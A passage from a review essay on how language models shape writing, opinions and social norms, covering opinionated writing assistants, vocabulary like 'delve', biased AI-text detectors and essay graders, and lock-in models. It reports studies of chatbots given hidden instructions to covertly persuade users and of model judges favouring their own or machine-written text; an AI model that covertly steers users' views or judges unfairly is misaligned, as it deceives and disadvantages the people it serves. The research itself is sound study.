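A writing assistant can also affect what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either for or against social media. With either version, people were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's side.

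Some participants probably followed the assistant to save time, since those who wrote fastest followed it most. But those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also followed it. In a survey after the task, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. Attitudes shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation whether the suggestions favoured or opposed social media. Most participants called the suggestions balanced.

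Jakesch and colleagues had not asked for people's opinions beforehand. A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, covered 2,582 people and subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Its second experiment measured attitudes first, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote shifted attitudes more than static text did. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

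Warning people that the assistant was biased, before or after they wrote, did not help. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely reason. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they spent their time evaluating the assistant's ideas and so had less chance to think of other ideas.

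These experiments measured attitudes in the same session. Studies of chatbot persuasion suggest that such effects fade, though chatting differs from writing with an assistant. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a pilot in which a chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. While the instructions were active, its users moved 0.17 standard deviations further towards that view than people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. About three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and nine weeks after the instructions ended it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

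*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for longer. A conversation with an AI moved them by 12.9 percentage points, and 1.9 of those points remained five to ten months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closest to testing an injunctive norm, because its participants rated how immoral certain acts were. The change in their ratings was still present after two weeks, but the samples were small and two weeks is too short to contradict the other studies.

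All these models had instructions to persuade. A cultural default is usually milder and nobody has chosen it as a message, so a single encounter probably has less effect. People meet defaults repeatedly, but repetition doesn't guarantee a large effect. The main experiment in the stealth study ran for eight weeks and hardly changed political views.

### Model wording in published text

Outside the laboratory, researchers can estimate how much published text was processed with a language model. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. They used each word's trend in 2021 and 2022 to project its frequency in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual frequency. The share of abstracts containing "potential", for example, was 5.2 percentage points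 higher than projected. If language models caused the excess, they must have processed at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts.

Combining words raises this minimum, because a model may put one word it overuses into one abstract and a different one into the next. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%, so Kobak and colleagues concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The pandemic had also brought many new words into abstracts, but those were mostly nouns about the disease, while the new words of 2024 were almost all stylistic, such as "delves" and "showcasing".

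Word counts can't distinguish an author who used a model from one who had picked up its vocabulary. Words appearing together provide some evidence, because a model can insert several at once, whereas words that people pick up from one another should spread somewhat separately. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that 59.3% of the papers containing "delve" in 2024 also contained "underscore", up from 1.3% in 2022. "Underscore" became about 12 times as common over that period, but that alone would have raised the share to only about 15%, so most of these authors had probably used a model directly.

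Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI-assisted sentences in other kinds of text in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*. For text written before ChatGPT existed, the same method gave estimates of 1.5% for consumer complaints and 2–3% for corporate press releases, so errors of about that size are likely.

| Text | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
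| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August) |
| Corporate press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September) |
| Corporate press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September) |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter) |

The shares rose quickly in 2023 and then levelled off or grew slowly. Liang and colleagues suggest that most of those willing to use AI may already have started, or that AI-assisted text may have become harder to recognise. The figures show that institutions use models, but not whether they retain the models' wording. To measure that, researchers would have to check whether staff at a UN office keep copying phrases from an AI-assisted release into later ones they write themselves.

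### From the page to speech

Speech is better evidence of unassisted reuse, because people can't paste a model's words into a conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they built a comparison series from other words, weighted so that their combined frequency followed the same trend as the word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimated ChatGPT's effect from the gap between the two after the release.

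In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above the comparison series 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It rose by about 30% in podcasts on education and business, but not in those on sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13. The analysis found no such rise when it was repeated with various earlier dates in place of the real release date. Some speakers may have learned the words from colleagues or articles instead of a chatbot, but they were still using them without help.

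In an experiment to test whether a chatbot alone could have this effect, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random for each player. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The effect was about as large as in studies of people talking to each other, though three minutes is a short delay.

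A change in favourite words is not a change in norms. If someone starts saying "delve" instead of "explore", nobody expects it of her or would think less of her for saying "explore". People also have little reason to resist calling a cup a mug, so the experiment can't show whether they would adopt a chatbot's view of how late a dinner guest may be.

### How "delve" became a word to avoid

People came to disapprove of using "delve". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of 1.29 million papers posted on arXiv between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, several studies identified words that ChatGPT overuses. From April, "delve", "intricate", "realm" and other words on their lists became less common. "Significant", which a less widely read study had identified, kept becoming more common.

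Geng and Trotta think the suspect words became rarer because authors kept using ChatGPT but removed the words that would give them away. If authors had stopped using models, "significant" should have fallen too, and "is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to avoid, should have recovered. But "significant" did not fall, and "is" and "are" kept declining. Other researchers attributed the fall in the suspect words to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta point out that it had already begun by then. An author can remove such words with a single instruction. When Geng and Trotta told a version of GPT-4o to revise abstracts without using four of the suspect words, those words became much rarer, though some remained.

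The podcast data suggest that both explanations are partly right. "Delve" peaked there in mid-2024, when GPT-4o became free to use and the word was already notorious. Yakura and colleagues found that when editing text, later GPT versions used it less than people do, so listeners and readers would have met it less often. But in a general sample of podcasts, its use fell to about 35% below the comparison series, which looks more like deliberate avoidance. If speakers had merely stopped picking it up, its use should have returned to the level of that series. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" did not attract the same ridicule, and people kept using them.

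Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, checked whether the rise and fall of "delve" was unusual. They divided computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2025 into overlapping three-year periods and picked the 100 words whose use changed most in each. Far more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period, while the number of topic words that did so varied much less between periods. The researchers don't claim to know whether authors or newer models caused this.

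People are also inconsistent in avoiding language associated with AI. The em dash is at least as notorious as "delve", yet *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that it has become more frequent in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports the same for congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI-generated text to match their own style but seldom removed the words associated with AI. They may not have known about the association, or may have felt the words suited them.

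Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that disapproval of AI style can make some people use AI more rather than less. In their model, a writer weighs the quality of a text against the effort of writing it, the effort of removing signs of AI, and the penalty if a reader or a detector decides that a machine wrote it.

Punishing writing that resembles ChatGPT's can lead a writer to use ChatGPT. Suppose her own draft is worth 9 points to her, and would be worth 10 without the dashes and stock phrases it shares with ChatGPT's writing. ChatGPT's draft has better arguments but far more of these features, so it is worth 7 points as it stands and 11 without them. If nobody minds the features, she uses her own draft. Now suppose readers punish them so severely that she has to remove them all. Most of the effort is in checking every line, which both drafts need, so it takes away 4 points from her own draft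 and 4.5 from ChatGPT's. Her draft is then worth 6 points and ChatGPT's 6.5, so she switches to ChatGPT's. A heavier penalty wouldn't change her choice, because she has already removed everything readers would punish.

The result holds only for some writers, and only if such features are easy to remove and lower the quality of a text. Others would use AI less, which might make their texts worse. Still, it means the disappearance of "delve" is poor evidence that people have stopped taking a model's suggestions. They may have cut the one word everyone recognises and kept the model's structure, argument and other words.

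### Who gains from standard wording

People can benefit from adopting what a model suggests. A customer in a dispute with her bank may know exactly what went wrong but not how to say it in the language that banks and regulators use. A model can write the letter for her in a minute. It matters little to her that the letter sounds like everybody else's, because she wanted help making it sound that way.

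The complaints that Liang and colleagues studied fit this picture imperfectly. In areas where fewer adults had a degree, about 19.9% of the text was AI-assisted in late 2024, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. But the share was 18.2% in the most urban areas and only 10.9% outside them, so some people who could have used the help were probably not getting it. Because these figures describe areas rather than individuals, the people using AI in a less educated area may be its graduates. A new firm with no personnel department has more need of a standard job advert, and among small companies advertising jobs, those founded after 2015 used AI for 14.1% of the text, compared with 4.0% for those founded before 1980.

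The experiments also found benefits. Students who could use AI wrote essays that scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions cut the average task time from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans. However, Indians accepted more suggestions, had to alter them in slightly more tasks, and gained less speed from each one. When a model's defaults resemble American writing, an Indian user has to do some extra work, and her text may still lose cultural details such as the goddess and the earthen lamps.

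People who rely most on a model for standard phrasing are also the most at risk when that phrasing goes out of favour. Kobak and colleagues found signs of AI use in about 5% of biomedical abstracts from Britain and Australia and about 20% of those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors who learned English as a second language may use models more. But Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use them just as often and be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words.

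If so, readers who treat "delve" as a sign of AI mostly identify the people who needed the help. Yakura and colleagues warn that such words may come to mark a speaker as less skilled. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) cites a study of computer science publishing by Haley Lepp and Daniel Scott Smith that found signs of language discrimination. An author in Seoul might get a reputation for using AI while an author in Sydney who uses the same model equally often does not.

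## Hardening: when a common practice becomes a required one

A reader who thinks less of an author for writing "delve" is enforcing a soft norm. Nobody has written it down, many readers have never heard of it, and an editor who likes the paper can ignore it. If a journal ran every submission through an AI detector and rejected those above a certain score, the norm would have hardened, and authors would find the same disapproval much harder to escape. Hardening, the last of the five steps, means that people tolerate less variation, make fewer exceptions, penalise departures more reliably and revise the practice more slowly when circumstances change.

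A practice can become more uniform without hardening. Suppose that 20 of a dining club's 40 members used to bring wine, and that chatbot suggestions raise the number to 38. If the hosts are as pleased as ever with the two who bring dessert, wine is still optional. But if the club starts fining everyone who doesn't bring wine, and half the members go on bringing dessert and pay the fine, the practice has hardened without becoming more uniform. Whether a practice has hardened depends on how people treat those who depart from it, not on how many follow it. Most of the evidence that model-assisted essays resemble one another shows only how common certain features are, not how readers treat essays that lack them.

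### Three marks of a norm

Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three signs that a model's wording has become a norm. First, people correct departures from it. Second, they expect others to use it and believe others expect it of them, so leaving it out calls for an explanation. Third, somebody writes it into templates, style guides or marking rubrics. In their example, teachers at a school adopt a model's phrases for feedback, reuse them across classes and put them into the rubric, after which a student who writes differently may lose marks. Nobody involved needs to know that the phrases came from a model. The example illustrates what would have to happen, and they don't claim that it has happened anywhere.

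These marks identify a norm, but a norm can still be soft. The friends who minded lateness corrected one another and expected punctuality, but would have excused a guest with a sick child. The marks don't show whether a norm allows exceptions or how quickly it can change, so those need a separate check. Still, writing a norm down usually slows its revision, and having software correct violations usually makes the penalty more certain.

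### Grammar checkers

When a grammar checker underlines a phrase and proposes another, what counts as correct depends on whose English the checker follows. A contributor to *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) points out that Grammarly lists Indian English as a variety, which could help to legitimise it. Another contributor argues that language models' formal writing, by contrast, has only one dominant English, the American standard. A user who asks for Nigerian English gets a text full of Nigerian Pidgin instead of the standard Nigerian English that handbooks describe. A lawyer in Lagos who wants a formal letter in her own standard English therefore has to choose between American English and Pidgin, neither of which she would use for that purpose.

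But the underline is a weak sanction, because the writer can dismiss it with a click and nobody else sees it. The practice becomes a requirement only if an editor or teacher rejects text with underlines in it, and then the editor or teacher is the one who has hardened it.

### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a text. Universities usually use these detectors to enforce a rule against passing off a machine's work as one's own. But the detector's only input is the text, so its estimate of authorship is based on style.

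In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used AI-text detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written and 5.1% of the Americans'. All seven flagged the same fifth of the Chinese students' essays.

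The suspected cause was predictability. A language model assigns a probability P to each word given the words before it, and the entropy of a text of N words is

−(1/N) × the sum of log P over its words

The lower this number, the more predictable the text. Machine-written text tends to score low, and so does prose by people with a small vocabulary. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), false alarms fell significantly when ChatGPT made the Chinese students' word choices sound more native. A student who wrote an essay without ChatGPT could therefore avoid suspicion by having ChatGPT revise the wording.

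Later work limits how far this result generalises. The two groups of essays came from people of different ages doing different tasks. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found that non-native writers were *less* predictable than native ones, because mistakes in complicated Czech word endings outweighed the effect of a small vocabulary. None of the three kinds of detector they tested showed a systematic bias against non-native writers. However, a simple detector they had trained mainly on newspapers and books flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, evidently because it classified the conventions of academic Czech as signs of machine writing.

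Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared two versions of each manuscript rather than the work of different writers. They ran 13 public detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers of English, before and after correction by a professional editor. The table gives the results of five detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which Park and colleagues treat as human-written throughout.

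| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same corrections led MAGE to rate a manuscript as more human and Fast-DetectGPT to rate it as more mechanical. An author can't meet such a standard by writing better, because each detector implies a different definition of good writing. The study had no native writers for comparison, and it ran every detector at its default settings, which a careful university would adjust.

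Commercial detectors do much better on human text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram kept false alarms to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. When Epoch AI tested three detectors, all the notable false alarms came from Originality.ai. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection to schools, responded to the 2023 study by saying that its own detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. But Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero and two other popular tools on academic abstracts and found that their errors still fell disproportionately on non-native authors.

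Even with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays a year could wrongly flag 500 of them. If errors were independent, a student who handed in ten honest essays would have a 4.9% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰). They probably aren't independent, since a student whose style resembles a model's is likely to be wrongly flagged again.

A detector can also be stricter than the policy it is used to enforce. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light editing by AI, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. If a university allows students to correct their grammar with AI, Pangram could still flag most students who do so. The same error arises in moderation when a platform treats every obscene comment as a violation. Over 96% of the AI rewrites escaped both detectors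 after a further step to make them sound human, so students who follow the policy openly are more likely to be penalized than those who set out to deceive.

Whether a flag leads to a penalty depends on the teacher. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes an instructor, Hahn, who questioned a student after Turnitin flagged a paper. The student immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings, and Hahn concluded that the tool was wrong. Hahn made an exception, so the practice had not fully hardened into a requirement, but the student needed evidence that most writers throw away.

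People who judge writing by a word instead of a score may leave less room for explanation. According to *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026), Nigerians objected to hearing that "delve" was a sign of cheating, because the word had been ordinary in their formal English long before ChatGPT.

### Essay graders

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that researchers have studied automated essay scoring since the 1960s and that software alone scores the English test PTE Academic. A grader that deducts points for departures from a rubric shows two features of a norm, correction and codification. Language models also apply a standard that nobody wrote into the rubric.

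Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, had a model score 12,100 essays by English learners with 11 first languages. The test's makers had already sorted the essays into low, medium and high proficiency. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to native speakers of European languages than to native speakers of East Asian languages. Because there were only three bands, some of the gap could be a real difference in skill within each band, but Gayed ruled out the mix of essays used to tune the model as the cause.

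*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models were strict about spelling and grammar, and offers a possible reason. Human markers adjust their expectations when they know the writer is a learner, but a model without that information may judge the essay against the standard of an idealised native speaker. The convention would then have hardened by losing an exception that teachers make without thinking about it. Correcting this takes fairly little work, since a small set of essays marked by people is enough to estimate the model's bias. But the correction may need repeating in each place, because *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between model and human markers is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

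### Whether models prefer their own style

If models that judge people's work favour writing like their own, people have a reason to write that way. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for this preference using 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in common use. Several models each wrote a new summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. A model then compared two summaries of the same person and picked the stronger.

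After allowing for differences in quality, Xu and colleagues found that the major models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries over human ones. The bias is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one, so a model with a bias of 82% picks its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In a simulation of hiring in 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

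No real employer took part, and the models saw only the summaries, without a job description. "Self-preference" may also be the wrong term for some of them. GPT-4o had one of the strongest biases against human writing but no consistent preference for its own summaries over other models'. It may have favoured machine-written prose, or a kind of polish that the quality controls missed. Either way, an applicant gains from using a model. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17–63% by telling the models to ignore who wrote the text, or by having several models vote.

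Other research suggests that early studies overstated self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined cases where a judging model voted for its own bad answer to a question. A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer, and so vote more or less at random. They therefore measured how much more likely the model was to vote for its own bad answer than for an equally bad one from another model. On one set of questions, a version of Google's Gemma had favoured its own inferior answers with an average probability of 43.5%, of which 22.9 percentage points remained after this correction. For some other models, nothing remained. Only 51% of the earlier examples were still statistically significant.

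*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in ten models after controlling for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on medical answers, but its size depended on the measure. One judge, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of its competitors' but had the most negative bias of any judge on a different measure. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models similar to themselves. Self-preference is therefore real in some settings, but it can't be assumed for a given model and task.

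Peer review provides evidence from real decisions. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) collected more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences and used vocabulary to estimate which texts a model had helped write. At one conference, ICLR, papers written without a model's help scored 5.12 on average from unassisted reviewers and 5.37 from assisted ones. Papers written with help scored 4.15 from unassisted reviewers and 4.78 from assisted ones. Assisted reviewers seemed to add 0.25 points to unassisted papers and 0.63 to assisted ones.

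The apparent favouritism disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared papers of similar quality. Assisted reviewers were kinder to weak papers in general, and machine-assisted papers were more often weak. Reviews written entirely by a model were even more lenient and barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) likewise found that models rated papers higher than human reviewers did. In its sample, 47 of 50 reviews by Llama contained phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 44 of 192 reviews by people.

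*LLM-REVal* (2025) reached a less reassuring result with papers written entirely by models. Model reviewers scored these papers higher than matched human papers. People judged the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps without knowing who had written each paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model's in 33.3%. Favouritism was most likely in those pairs, so the percentages don't describe a typical pair.

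A reviewer who praises nearly everything does not turn any common practice into a required one. If anything, harsh verdicts become less likely. This leniency could still make papers more alike, because it removes the penalty for submitting what a model produces by default.

### The lock-in argument

People who worry about hardening often have a larger process in mind, in which models and their users narrow each other's habits until change becomes very difficult. The argument has five premises:

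1. Models' defaults are narrower than the range of things people do by themselves.
2. Many people use the same few models.
3. Institutions use models to judge what people produce.
4. People adopt the defaults.
5. Developers train later models on the result.

If all five hold, each round narrows the practice further and leaves fewer examples of any alternative.

There is good evidence that models have narrow defaults. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites several studies that trace much of the narrowing to the training that makes models helpful and safe.

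The premise about sharing matters because users of the same model tend to get the same mistakes. Suppose ten employers each use a different screening model, and each model has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain good applicant. If the errors are independent, all ten reject her about once in ten million cases (0.2¹⁰). If all ten use the same model in the same way, they all reject her 20% of the time. Computer scientists call this reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture. Liapis and Panagopoulos apply the idea to language. Innovations from scattered people partly cancel out, whereas suggestions from a shared model push everyone in the same direction. In practice, errors are usually neither fully independent nor identical. The leading models' errors about American manners, for example, had a correlation of about one half, and employers can give the same model different instructions.

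Institutions are increasingly using models to judge work, at least where reviewers are short of time. A model had substantially modified 26.65% of the reviews at the latest ICLR conference that Sharma and colleagues studied, nearly twice the previous year's share. But a person still submitted those reviews, and reviewers who worked with a model were much less lenient than a model working alone.

The weakest premise is that people will conform. They do adopt models' suggestions while they write, but their incentives conflict. Résumé screeners may favour machine prose, while detectors penalize it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports in its title that such essays fare worse with universities. Someone applying for both a degree and a job may therefore have reason to sound like a model only in the job application.

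Models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare forms. But Liapis and Panagopoulos cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which this collapse did not occur as long as generated text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. They also point out that the social half of the process doesn't need any retraining. A phrase that a ministry puts into its templates will keep circulating whatever happens to the model that wrote it.

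### Simulations and proofs of lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, proved a condition under which people and an AI talk each other into a false belief. Each of N − 1 users keeps measuring some unknown quantity and reports her current belief to the AI, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result. The AI gives each user's confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The users don't realise that the AI's belief partly repeats theirs, so they count the same evidence twice. The group is certain never to settle on the truth if

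(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The AI's confidence goes out to N − 1 users at a weight of λ₂ and comes back from each of them at a weight of λ₁, so each round trip multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is above 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon can't change anybody's mind. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, confidence roughly quadruples on every trip.

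The threshold looks low because it assumes that the weight the AI gives each user stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI instead divided a total weight of 1 equally among them, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), the expression would reduce to λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each voice less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

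Conventions may be more vulnerable to mistaken beliefs than facts are, because people can change a convention by acting on what they believe about it. Measuring a mountain again can correct a mistake about its height. But if people are wrong about how late dinner guests arrive, they may start arriving that late themselves, and a new measurement will then confirm what they believed.

Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted on four disputed opinions from a Reddit forum. The authority learned its views from the group. On all four topics, the group's views ended up clustered near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had instructions on how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. The experiment shows how a model behaves when told to defer, and people may behave differently.

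Qiu and colleagues' third test used a year of real conversations between ChatGPT and about 167,000 people. If the loop exists, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one. On the main measure, which covered ideas about morals, politics and religion, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides its training data, and people may have used it for different tasks.

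*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) models retraining mathematically. Simple models learn from a public body of text and add their output to it, predicting each word from the few that precede it. A word with frequency p is missing from a generated batch of M words with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. A word that appears once in 100,000 words therefore has about a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of 100,000. On average, a rare word's frequency doesn't change, but if generated text replaces all the public text, a word that drops out once can't return.

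The outcome depends on what people publish. Under what Riis calls descriptive publication, models publish whatever they generate, and the text loses its long-range structure until a model gains nothing by looking further ahead. Some of that structure survives under normative publication, where text is selected by a standard such as quality, correctness or novelty. "Normative" here doesn't imply that anybody thinks the standard is morally binding. The theorem about normative publication covers only standards that require long-range structure and are applied gradually, without a sharp cutoff. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models obey the same equations.

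A demanding editor may preserve richness that indiscriminate reuse would destroy, which complicates the worry about hardening. What the editor demands matters more than how strict the editor is. Code has to run and a proof has to be valid, whatever is fashionable, but Riis notes that in open-ended prose, selection may only reinforce the preferences editors already have. A reviewer who rewards papers for sounding familiar would do little to keep unusual ones in circulation.

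### Law that runs as code

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that code-driven law, meaning legal rules written as software that applies them automatically, freezes the future. Whoever writes the code has to decide in advance how it will treat cases nobody has foreseen, whereas a court can reinterpret an old statute when such a case arrives.

The legal scholar Laurence Diver makes a related argument in a post for COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, drawing partly on Hildebrandt's earlier work. A person can interpret a written rule, object to it or disobey it. Software removes these options by allowing only what its designer provided for. Diver calls this a normative shortcut because the designer can make people behave in a certain way without waiting for them to accept the rule. Models that predict court decisions could have a slower effect. If lawyers raise only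 the arguments that a model predicts will win, judges hear fewer new ones, and the law adapts less well to social change.

The argument is strong on exceptions but weaker on revision. A program can't excuse a guest whose train broke down unless someone wrote in a provision for that. But its owner may be able to change it for everyone overnight, faster than any parliament could change a law. Whether the program's rules stay fixed depends on whether the owner has a reason to change them and whether the people affected can demand it. Diver's point about prediction is explicitly speculative, and a lawyer whose case is hopeless by conventional standards still has good reason to try something new.

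### Dictionaries, local norms and repeal

Older technologies hardened conventions into rules long before computers did. Dictionaries fixed spellings, schools marked down dialect, and etiquette books prescribed how to set a table. Liapis and Panagopoulos accept this but argue that AI models combine several features in a new way. A model composes new wording for the situation at hand, offers it while the writer is still working out what she means, and does so for huge numbers of people at once. A few companies supply the wording, and their users can't see how they chose it. A dictionary has named editors, and a reader who dislikes an entry can consult another dictionary. These differences are real, but they concern how a standard spreads rather than how reliably it is enforced, since a schoolteacher with a dictionary could correct mistakes as consistently as any grammar checker.

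A model also has an advantage over an etiquette book because it can take the local situation into account. If it could learn each community's norms, communities could use the same model without adopting the same standard. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. A newcomer, played by a small model, joined a group of AI agents discussing difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and its members refused to share their reasoning with anyone who broke it. The 48 norms were deliberately silly so that no model could know them from training.

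With only a memory of past discussions, the newcomer mostly failed to learn the norm, even when a leading commercial model wrote its replies. It did much better when a separate component looked for norms and edited its messages, but the results varied widely by type of norm. It also copied habits that the group didn't enforce. In one test, members had to include a certain symbol and happened to use three other quirks. The newcomer treated all four as rules, and such copying persisted when Wynn and colleagues penalised it.

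Real norms usually make more sense than "brimble", and people often explain them, so models may do better outside the laboratory. But the copying error matters for hardening. In the dinner example, guests at first came at a quarter to eight only because of the bus. A model that can't tell a habit from a norm might tell a new guest that he *must* come then. If enough newcomers believed this and began to correct one another, the habit would become the norm the model had mistaken it for.

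A third objection is that flexibility favours whoever the person in charge happens to like. Xu and colleagues cite many studies in which recruiters treated applicants unfairly because of their race, sex or age. Less discretion would be welcome there, but replacing people with models doesn't guarantee fair treatment. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites research in which model reviewers favoured papers from elite institutions and by well-known authors, a familiar human prejudice. Hiding the names guards against this, and works equally well with human reviewers.

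Finally, people can contest and repeal a fixed rule. Fannie Mae could drop its minimum score of 620 on a particular date because it had set that minimum itself, whereas the women in Bicchieri's example, who all dislike the veil, have no authority they can ask to repeal the norm. Codification may therefore slow a norm's drift but make deliberate change easier. Change is easier only if the people affected can find the rule and somebody has the power to change it. A student punished under a published university policy can ask for the detector's error rate and appeal, but an author whose reviewer merely feels that her abstract sounds wrong may never learn which word caused the problem.

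## How to detect that a model is setting the norm it measures

A model's accuracy can't show whether people have changed their behavior because of it. If booking software predicts that guests will arrive within 25 minutes, it is right whether they would have arrived by then anyway or are hurrying to keep their tables. Similarly, a detector's error rate measures how often it is wrong, but not whether students have changed how they write because of the detector.

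A model's accuracy can even improve because the model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients expected to survive that long. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most. Without it they die sooner, which makes the model's predictions more accurate.

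In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with treatment and 20% without. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This measure rises from 0.65 to 0.75 once the hospital starts using the model, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would call the model a success.

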